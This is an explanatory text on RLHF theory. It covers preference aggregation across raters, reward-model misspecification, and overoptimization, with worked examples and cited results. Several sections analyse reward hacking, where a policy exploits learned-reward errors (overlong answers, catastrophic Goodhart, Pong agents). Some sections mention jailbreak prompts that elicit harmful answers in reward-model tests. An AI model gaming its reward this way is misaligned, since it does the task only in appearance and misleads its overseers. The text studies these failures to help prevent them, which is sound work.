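Dong and colleagues also split the reward model's excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss arises because responses with identical features must share a score. The agreement cost is the rest, which arises because no scalar reward fits the choice probabilities that the features can distinguish. Richer features reduce the first part and can increase the second. In the two-to-one cycle, if the features merge the first and third responses, every remaining win rate is 50%, so all the excess is embedding loss. If the features separate those responses, the same amount becomes agreement cost.

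In experiments with joke ratings and sushi rankings, Dong and colleagues found that the agreement cost rose with the number of feature dimensions, and that the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. The tradeoff alone cannot explain that minimum, because if the richer features include the coarser ones, the model can still represent every reward it could before, and the best achievable loss on unlimited data cannot rise. An imperfect fit or limited data could produce the minimum. In principle, then, a larger network does not raise the loss, but it cannot bring the loss below the agreement cost.

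### Borda count in place of average reward

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, her mood or the instructions she received. They prove that maximum likelihood on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one drawn at random, even when no reward fits the pool.

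The proof is short if the developer compares every pair equally often and the model can give each response any score. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each response's reward is zero, which means

Σ_b σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the pool's probability of choosing a over b, and counts as one half when a and b are the same. The right side is proportional to the Borda count of a. The left side is an increasing function of r̂(a), and it is the same function for every response. A higher Borda count therefore always means a higher learned reward.

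Ranking by Borda count can differ greatly from ranking by average reward. Suppose 60% of raters value A at 1 and B at 0, while 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. If raters always pick the response they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher learned reward, although its average is 0.6 and B's is 4. No algorithm could determine from these data alone which response has the higher average, because the comparisons would be the same if the second group valued B at 0.1 instead of 10, and A would then have the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons with hidden context do not always identify the ranking by average reward.

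The example would be easier if the raters were inconsistent. If both groups followed the Bradley-Terry model with these rewards, the first would choose A only 73% of the time, which would show that its preference is weak. A would then win 44% of the pooled comparisons, so B would rank above A.

Borda count is the same as majority rule when there are two responses, but with more it can overrule a majority that is right. Suppose 60% of raters value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1. A beats each of the others 60% of the time and has by far the highest average value. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, so the learned reward ranks B first. Removing C, which nobody likes best, would put A back on top. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the known defects that RLHF inherits from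 Borda count include that it can reject a response that, like A, beats every other one head to head.

Raters may also gain by misreporting. If the 60% group claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which breaks the assumption that choices reflect rewards.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking matches average reward if raters' deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses, and if the distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Disagreement then resembles ordinary noise. The first condition fails when a particular response matters greatly to a few people. Their example is a college-admissions assistant whose mostly high-income users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The learned reward discourages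 the assistant from mentioning the grants, although the students who need this information would gain far more than the other users would lose.

### When the pool changes

Return to the raters with A at 1 or B at 10, and let the first group's share fall from 60% to 45%. The learned difference between A and B goes from +0.41 to −0.20, so the ranking flips although nobody has changed their mind. This violates stationarity through recruitment alone. (Change within the same raters over time is a separate problem.)

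The flip makes the ranking match average reward, but only by luck. A has the higher average only when the first group exceeds about 91% of the pool, so the learned ranking is wrong whenever that group's share is between 50% and 91%. Combining old and new data doesn't solve the problem either. An equal mix of the two pools chooses A 52.5% of the time, so the reward model favours A while the current pool favours B. Adding more of the old comparisons would strengthen that error.

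The mix of instructions given to raters can have the same effect as the mix of raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on the combined data, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both. By setting the proportion of each kind of label, a developer therefore decides how to trade off the two goals, perhaps without intending to.

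*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about people: a developer who pools labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors implicitly adopts an aggregation rule. How much the makeup of the group matters depends on whether demographic groups differ on the question being asked. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, chose between actions in described situations. Their tendency to choose actions showing a given trait was consistent across the recorded demographic groups, so a different mix of ages or genders would probably have changed the results little. But raters can still disagree strongly within groups that have the same average, and the sample could not show much about differences between countries.

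### How much average reward is lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the damage with a ratio they call distortion. It is the best achievable average reward divided by the learned policy's average reward, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited comparisons. Each user's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward differences multiplied by a number β. Users choose more consistently when β is larger. If they choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 with probability 99%, β is about 4.6.

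With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.34 when β is 4.6. The reason is that strong preferences affect choices less than proportionally. Suppose 2.3% of users give one special response a reward of 1 and everything else 0, while the rest give the special response 0 and everything else 0.01. The minority choose the special response 99% of the time, and the majority choose against it 51.1% of the time. The two effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits 50–50 and the data cannot reveal which response is special. Yet its average reward is 0.023, and that of every other response is 0.0098. If there are many responses, guessing will almost never find it.

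Standard RLHF does worse than this unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is at most D², or 5.5 in the example, when there is no limit on how far the policy can move, and at least about β when β is large. In their setting, DPO has the same distortion. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β.

For example, let β be 4.6, and suppose 95.5% of users value A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 4.5% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Suppose also that C appears in the data 99 times as often as A or B. The fitted reward model then ranks A and B mainly by how often each beats C. B does so 5.4% of the time and A 4.8%, so B ranks higher. If the reference policy almost never produces C, the KL limit ensures that the trained policy rarely produces it either. Training therefore shifts the policy to B, even though B's average reward is 0.045 and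 A's is 0.21.

This failure occurs only when the comparison data differ greatly from what the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy, as they usually do. If developers instead choose pairs in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper bound for any β.

Typical losses may be much smaller. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) simulated a population with personas calibrated to real users. The standard fit disagreed with the population's average preference on only 12% of pairs, even though its weight vector pointed 63° away from the true average. When feature differences are Gaussian, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of the raters' weights in which raters with more consistent choices count for less. A rater's weighting in that average falls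 in inverse proportion to the strength of her preferences, so in this case her total influence levels off instead of vanishing. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the fit ignores raters with extremely strong preferences.

The proposed remedy replaces the usual loss with one that counts only wrong predictions, so that the model matches the majority on each pair. This cut the disagreement to 8%. The method is consistent if individual rewards are distributed symmetrically around the average, since the majority and the average then agree. In the example where raters put A at 1 or B at 10, the rewards are not symmetric, and the method also picks A. The method's error shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times the data, compared with four times under the standard theorem.

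### Learning more from each rater

Collecting more comparisons of the usual kind does not identify average reward, but collecting several judgements from the same person can. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study the case where each sampled user judges the same pair on the same task d times. The required d grows only as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average reward between two models. If the method instead averages each user's constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, d must be of order 1/Δ². For a gap of 0.01, and ignoring constants, these are 4.6 and 10,000 judgements respectively.

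The logarithm comes from writing the reward difference as an infinite series in powers of the user's choice probability. Using d judgements gives unbiased estimates of the first d terms, and the later terms shrink exponentially in d. Averaging over many users then removes the noise in these estimates.

Available data fall well short of this. Aiyer and Shao cite a release from Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Users averaged fewer than three votes each, and may never have judged the same pair twice. The theorem also requires repeated judgements to be independent, but a person who remembers her first answer may repeat it.

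Response times are another measure of how strong a preference is, since people tend to decide faster when they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that response times can make the average preference identifiable when choices alone cannot. The proof assumes that raters accumulate evidence until it reaches a boundary, then decide. In practice, raters might also answer slowly because the response takes a long time to read.

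### Reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose representing the disagreement with a distributional reward model, which outputs a distribution of possible rewards for each response, for example a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The model's probability that raters prefer response a to response b is then Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Training maximizes the likelihood of the observed choices.

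This method detected the mixed instructions in the Anthropic data without any information about them. The response itself explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A developer can also score each response by a low quantile of its distribution, which penalizes responses that raters disagree about. With the 1% quantile, a version that outputs probabilities for a set of reward levels scored the harmful answer higher on 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 32.1% when it used the mean. The standard model's rate was 25.1%, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

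Detecting disagreement is easier than resolving it. If 60% of raters always choose A over B, this model must also give A the higher mean to match that rate, because Φ exceeds one half only when μ_A exceeds μ_B.

### Separate policies for separate groups

If the developer knows which group a user belongs to, the policy doesn't have to give everyone the same thing. In the 60–40 example, giving each rater her favourite yields an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6, more than the 4 from giving everyone B.

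One can train on each group separately if the groups are disjoint, but real groups overlap, and K of them can form up to 2^K combinations, each with little data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead uses a single policy that depends on group membership and satisfies the optimal bound D in every named group at once. The total number of comparisons needed grows logarithmically with the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share, so it is ten times as high when the smallest group is 1% of the population as when it is 10%. In a test with human ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a single policy that ignored groups.

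Brodkey and colleagues also show that D cannot be improved in the worst case, because group membership may be unrelated to preferences. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite response that the policy can give, distortion approaches 1. The developer must therefore choose groups that predict preferences and know each user's membership during training and deployment. Inferring hidden groups from choices is harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the types of rater in a mixed pool, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

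### Replacing the reward with a game

Nash learning from human feedback estimates how often the pool prefers each response to each other one, rather than fitting a scalar reward. It then looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists if policies may randomize. In the two-to-one cycle, this policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time.

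Gölz and colleagues prove that this method attains the optimal distortion D, with or without a KL limit. Let π be the learned policy and π* the permitted policy with the highest average reward U. Because π wins at least half its comparisons with π*, and because the logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the range of possible rewards,

0 ≤ β · (U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π*)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

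Rearranging gives U(π*)/U(π) ≤ 1/(4ℓ), which equals D. The argument for standard RLHF needs the straight-line bound twice, hence D².

In the three-response example where Borda count chose B, Nash learning chooses A, which beats both of the others. It still fails in the 60–40 example, because A wins most comparisons there too. If the first group falls to 45%, it switches to B. Nash learning doesn't need a scalar reward to exist, but its choice still depends on who is in the pool. According to the economics survey, some of the work connecting such methods to voting theory is not yet settled practice.

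### Written guidelines

A developer can also try to prevent the disagreement by giving raters one standard. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labellers pages of guidance on ranking answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. If every rater applied such a document the same way, a single r* would exist again, and hiring different people would not change it. But this r* would measure how good a response is according to the guidelines, and the theorem's guarantee would not extend to what raters or users themselves want.

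It is hard to tell how closely raters follow their guidelines. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert says that outsiders usually don't see the guidelines and can't check whether the trained model reflects them. He also leaves open whether raters follow the guidelines or their own values. Guidelines can settle whether a false answer should lose to a true one, but raters still have to decide how much unhelpfulness to accept to avoid a small risk of harm. If two vendors' raters decide this differently, the learned ranking again depends on how many labels each vendor supplies.

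## A reward model held fixed while the policy moves

In the simplest form of RLHF, the developer collects comparisons once, trains the reward model once, and then trains the policy against it for thousands of updates. The comparisons contain responses from the reference policy, but the reward model has to score responses from the current policy, which become less like those in the comparisons as training continues. This distribution shift occurs even if a single rater judges every pair by the same r* and the prompts never change. Whether more data can correct the resulting errors depends on realizability.

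Suppose a response is a single number a, such as its length in pages, and its true reward is a − a²/4, which rises to 1 at a = 2 and then falls. The reference policy's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model is a straight line. To exclude other sources of error, assume the developer fits the line by least squares to the true rewards of an unlimited number of responses. The fitted slope is 0.75, the average slope of the true reward over this range.

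| a | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.04 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.54 | −3.00 |

Between 0 and 1, the line explains 99.3% of the variation in reward, is never off by more than 0.042, and correctly ranks a = 1 highest. But it keeps rising beyond 1, so training pushes the policy toward ever larger values of a. At a = 6, the model predicts a reward of about 4.5, but the true reward is −3. More responses between 0 and 1 would leave the slope at 0.75, whereas a line fitted to responses between 5.5 and 6.5 would have a slope of −2.

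If the reward model were quadratic instead, realizability would hold and the old responses would be enough, in principle, to find the peak. With noisy rewards, though, predicting the reward at a = 2 as precisely as that of a typical response between 0 and 1 takes about 290 times as many observations, and at a = 6 about 55,000 times as many. So in this example misspecification alone does no harm, and shift alone only increases the amount of data needed. With both, the policy ends up far worse than where it started, even with unlimited data.

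### Why the best fit changes with the policy

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this argument for reward models in general. Let L_π(θ) be the expected loss on comparisons when both responses come from policy π. With unlimited comparisons from the reference policy, training finds θ°, the parameters that minimize L under that policy. Once the policy has moved to π_i, the developer would rather have θ*, the parameters that minimize L under π_i. By definition,

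L_{π_i}(θ°) ≥ L_{π_i}(θ*),

and the two sides are usually equal only before the first update. Ordinary RLHF is therefore inconsistent as a way of estimating θ*. The policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy, generally inherits the problem.

The argument depends on the true reward r* lying outside the model class, which Ackermann and colleagues take to be the normal case. If r* were in the class, its parameters would minimize the loss under every policy. Statisticians call this problem covariate shift under misspecification, and Ackermann and colleagues adopt a remedy from Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper on it.

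### Reweighting the old comparisons

The remedy, importance weighting, refits the reward model to the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. The weight of a pair (y₁, y₀) is

w = [π_i(y₁|x) · π_i(y₀|x)] / [π_ref(y₁|x) · π_ref(y₀|x)].

If the current policy is three times as likely as the reference policy to give one response and twice as likely to give the other, the pair gets a weight of six. The weight doesn't depend on the probabilities of the prompt or the rater's choice, because neither has changed. The weighted loss on old pairs then has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on new pairs, so the developer needs no new labels.

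In the straight-line example, a line fitted to responses spread evenly around c has a slope of 1 − c/2, which is positive when c is below 2, zero at 2 and negative above it. A developer who could refit the line as the policy moved would guide the policy to the true optimum, even though no line fits the whole curve. But this requires some responses near a = 2, and no weighting can supply them if the reference policy never goes above 1.

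Language models do not have this absolute barrier, because they give every possible response some positive probability, but they have a practical version of it. Let W be the largest possible weight, C_l the largest possible loss on a pair, and R_n the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the reward class can fit random noise. Ackermann and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the weighted estimate θ̃ satisfies

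L_{π_i}(θ̃) − L_{π_i}(θ*) ≤ 4W · R_n + W · C_l · √(2 log(2/δ)/n).

Since R_n normally shrinks like 1/√n, the right side goes to zero and the estimate is consistent. But the whole right side is multiplied by W, so keeping the bound at the same level takes W² times as many comparisons. Suppose the current policy is 10% more likely than before to produce each token of two 50-token responses. Each response is then about 117 times as likely, the pair has a weight of about 13,800, and W² is about 190 million. With weights this large, a handful of pairs can determine the fit.

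Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect estimate of θ* would not guarantee the best policy. Such an estimate would minimize the comparison loss on the current policy's responses, but the next updates will change the policy again.

### How well reweighting worked

Ackermann and colleagues first tried the exact importance weights on a small problem with two-dimensional responses, a bumpy true reward, and a reward model with only four hidden units. Under ordinary RLHF, the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with these weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds.

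For language models, the researchers made two compromises. They retrained the reward model only after every 100,000 samples, because retraining after every policy update would take too much compute. They also flattened the weights, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001. After each retraining, they measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original reference policy. They used a larger reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, in place of a human rater, both to label about 278,000 pairs for the summarization task and to measure how often the final policy's response beat the dataset's own.

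| Task and model | Before RLHF | DPO | Ordinary RLHF | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
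| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The method beat ordinary RLHF in every row, by a wide margin on summaries and by a few points on the chatbot task. It also won when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the final judgements, with win rates of 70.4% and 57.0%.

The gains are better evidence for the whole procedure than for importance weighting. Raising the weights to the power 0.001 turns a weight of one million into 1.014, and a pair that has become e²⁰⁰ times less likely keeps a weight of 0.82, so the reward model trained on nearly the original mix of pairs. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, ordinary RLHF won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the starting point of the KL penalty while keeping the old reward model reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining 4.2 points were measured with one random seed, and results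 for this model varied between seeds with a standard deviation of two to three points.

That ablation also suggests that the original policy could still improve under the same reward model, since letting it move further helped. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF also helped, but less than the full method did.

### Overoptimization against a gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the experimental design in which a large model replaces the human rater. Measuring overoptimization with people would take a huge number of judgements, because someone would have to rate the policy's responses at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead treated the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the true reward and called it the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing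 the one with the higher score. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels.

They optimized policies against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Best-of-n has a known divergence from the reference policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.) If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

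Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd),

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the gain gives way to loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at e times its peak distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

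Larger reward models had smaller β, so the gold reward reached a higher peak, at a larger KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

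Random error in the reward model cannot by itself explain the decline. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a higher learned reward then selects equally for true reward and noise, so true reward rises half as much as learned reward, but it doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the training distribution. Their example is a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better and keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They had seen policies write overlong answers in other experiments.

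The straight-line example has the same flaw, and it reproduces the best-of-n formula exactly. Let the reference responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and the same variance as before, 1/12. The fitted slope is still 0.75, and training with a KL penalty raises the mean without changing the variance. The learned reward then rises by 0.306d, while the true reward changes by d(0.306 − 0.042d). The true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 13.5 nats and returns to its starting value at 54 nats. The example already assumes unlimited data, so only a richer reward class could reduce β. This fits the finding that larger reward models had smaller β. But the real models also had limited data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline was due to misspecification and how much to estimation error.

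### Later measurements

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) found a similar rise and fall for DPO and related methods. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2024) used the gold-reward design to test ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models to make any one model's errors harder to exploit, and found that they reduced overoptimization.

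Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model every response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A policy within K nats of the reference policy can then gain at most

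σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound combines two facts about normally distributed rewards. Moving the policy K nats can raise the mean reward by at most σ√(2K), and the best of N rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant, so N here is about 2pM. Moving further than about log(pM) nats therefore brings no more true reward and risks overoptimization. If every response were relevant to every prompt, using 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) would raise that limit from 7.1 nats to 13.3 and the largest possible gain by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

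Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, a fitted linear function of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a linear function of √M. A linear function of log M explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The policies came from best-of-n and from reweighting sampled responses, without reinforcement learning.

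The theorem gives an upper limit on what M comparisons can support. To show that a policy can nearly reach this limit, Aouad and colleagues use a reward model that equals the expected true reward given the data. A misspecified model cannot equal that expectation. In the straight-line example, more comparisons would keep raising the theorem's limit, but the best stopping point would stay at 13.5 nats. So a developer can't determine a safe KL budget from the size of the dataset alone.

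### Low average error, high regret

These measurements are averages, which can hide a large error on a rare response. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study when a low average error on the training distribution guarantees low regret. They call a data distribution safe, for a given average error ε and regret L, if every reward model with error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. (They measure error and regret as fractions of their possible ranges.)

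If the data give every response some positive probability, there is always an ε small enough to make the distribution safe. But the guaranteed ε is proportional to the probability of the rarest response. With one prompt and a single step, it is about 0.7 times L times that probability, where L is the regret the developer accepts, and no guarantee could allow an ε more than √2 times as large. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and the developer accepts a regret of 10%, the guarantee requires an average error below 0.00000007.

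With realizability and adequate coverage, enough data would bring the error below any such threshold. If the approximation error exceeds the threshold, the guarantee does not apply, however large the dataset.

A KL penalty doesn't remove the difficulty. Fluri and colleagues prove that RLHF remains unsafe in their sense if every prompt has a bad response that the reference policy gives a low enough probability. The closed-form solution of the penalized objective shows how small an error in the reward model can be enough. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million, all other responses have the same learned reward, and τ is 0.1. The trained policy gives the harmful answer half the time once the reward model overrates it by τ · log(1,000,000), or about 1.4. This adds 0.0000014 to the average error, and only about two comparisons in a million contain the answer. The resulting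 policy is 6.2 nats from the reference policy.

Fluri and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in many styles, including different languages or a cat emoji in place of every space, and some styles will be almost absent from the data. Collecting more of a missing style helps only until the policy shifts to another. If there are 100 styles that share no responses, at least one of them makes up at most 1% of the responses in any dataset. A reward model can be badly wrong about that style and still meet an error tolerance of 1%.

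These worst-case results prove that a bad reward model with low error exists, but not that training would find it. A network that has learned to penalize harmful instructions in fifty styles may well penalize them in a fifty-first. Fluri and colleagues call their results weak evidence about whether current methods are ready for high-stakes use. But the theorems do show that low test error alone is not enough to infer safety.

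### When errors have heavy tails

The harmful answer in that example had a fixed probability and a moderate error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where rare responses can have errors of any size. It writes the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

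The construction replaces a tiny fraction of responses with ones that have enormous errors. Suppose responses with a learned reward above t have probability 1/t² under the reference policy. Raising the probability of exceeding 10,000 from one in a hundred million to one in a thousand adds about 20 to the average learned reward but only about 0.01 nats to the KL divergence, so a KL penalty barely increases. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t), reaching the same one-in-a-thousand probability would add about 10 nats. The construction leaves the other 99.9% of responses unchanged, so if the true reward has light tails, its average hardly moves. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

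They also prove that if the true reward V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without bound. The outcome in practice therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. For two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, the scores of sampled text looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences also didn't find a way to raise the average reward much with little KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

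This is good news about one kind of failure, although it covers only two models and a limited search. It is much weaker evidence against overoptimization in general. In the straight-line example with normally distributed responses, the learned reward is normally distributed and the error has light tails, so both would pass the test. The true reward still collapses because the error is not independent of it. Both depend on a, and the error grows as the true reward falls. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice.

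Kwa and colleagues' negative result shows that catastrophic policies exist, but training may not produce them. They think it more likely that the learned reward and the divergence both grow large. Capping the learned reward would rule out the catastrophic policies.

### Does staying near the reference policy help?

A natural reply to all of this is that trained policies don't go to a = 6. Developers use a KL penalty, stop early and check the results, so the policy stays where the reward model is accurate. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound that makes it possible to test this reply. Let ε₂ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. The difference between a policy's value under the learned reward and its value under the true reward is at most

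C · ε₂, where C = √(1 + χ²).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's prompts and responses from those in the training data. In the derivation, the error on the policy's responses is an average over the training responses, weighted by how much more likely each is under the policy than in the training data. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then separates the size of the weights, C, from the size of the errors. Tang and colleagues allow any reward model with outputs between 0 and 1 and don't assume realizability.

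Under realizability, the developer can offset a larger C by collecting more comparisons to shrink ε₂. Misspecification adds an approximation error, which C also multiplies and more comparisons cannot remove.

For a policy with a given KL divergence, C is at least e^(KL/2) by Jensen's inequality. Best-of-n comes close to this minimum, with C = n/√(2n − 1), because it never makes a response more than n times as likely. If a policy shifts a normal distribution without changing its spread, as in the straight-line example, C is e^KL. The table assumes ε₂ = 0.01.

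| Policy | KL (nats) | C for best-of-n | Bound on the error | C for a normal shift of equal KL | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 0.03 | 6.3 | 0.06 |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.9 | 22 | 0.22 | 370 | 3.7 |
| Best of 60,000 | 10.0 | 173 | 1.7 | 22,000 | 220 |

The reply holds for a policy within about 2 nats, where an accurate reward model remains accurate enough whether or not it is realizable. At 6 nats the guarantee is weak for best-of-n and empty for the normal shift, because rewards between 0 and 1 can never be wrong by more than 1. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further. Ackermann and colleagues plot runs that extend to tens of nats. At 40 nats, C is at least 485 million.

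A policy can still do well where the bound is empty. In the straight-line example, the actual gap between learned and true reward grows in proportion to the KL divergence. The gap is 0.04 at 1 nat, where the bound is 0.08, and 0.21 at 5 nats, where the bound is 4.4. The true reward keeps rising until 13.5 nats. Many policies evidently do well far beyond the region the theory covers, but their success is an empirical finding about particular reward models and tasks.

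The reply also relies on the KL divergence, which developers usually average over prompts. A policy that is unchanged on 99% of prompts and 100 nats away on the remaining 1% has an average of only 1 nat. Tang and colleagues separate C into a prompt factor and a response factor, and the response factor depends on the worst prompt instead of the average one. The prompt factor grows when users ask things that the comparison data rarely contained, which no KL penalty on responses can prevent. A developer also can't compute the bound from ordinary data, because ε₂ measures the distance to a true reward that nobody observes. Fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses would reduce C directly but would require more human labels.

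## A reward model retrained alongside the policy

If a reward model is accurate only on old responses, the developer can collect new ones. In each round of iterated, or online, RLHF, the current policy generates responses, raters compare them, the developer refits the reward model, and the policy trains on the new scores. Each refit covers the responses the policy now gives, so it can correct errors that the policy exploited in the previous round. But the standard guarantee assumes independent comparisons and a fixed reward, and retraining violates both assumptions. The comparisons are not independent because earlier labels shape the policy that produces later responses, and the reward changes with each refit.

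### From Pong to weekly updates

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) already retrained the reward model alongside the policy when they brought RLHF to deep networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare clips one or two seconds long. The agent trained on the predicted reward while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward predictor trained on all the comparisons so far. The researchers chose policy-gradient algorithms because these cope well with a changing reward. They also made the rate of labelling inversely proportional to elapsed time, so each doubling of the training time added roughly the same number of labels.

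To test whether the later labels mattered, they trained a predictor only on comparisons from the beginning of training. The labels came from the task's own score, so human inconsistency could not have affected them. Agents trained with this predictor did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys. Early clips probably contained many lost points and few won ones, so the predictor had little chance to learn the value of winning a point.

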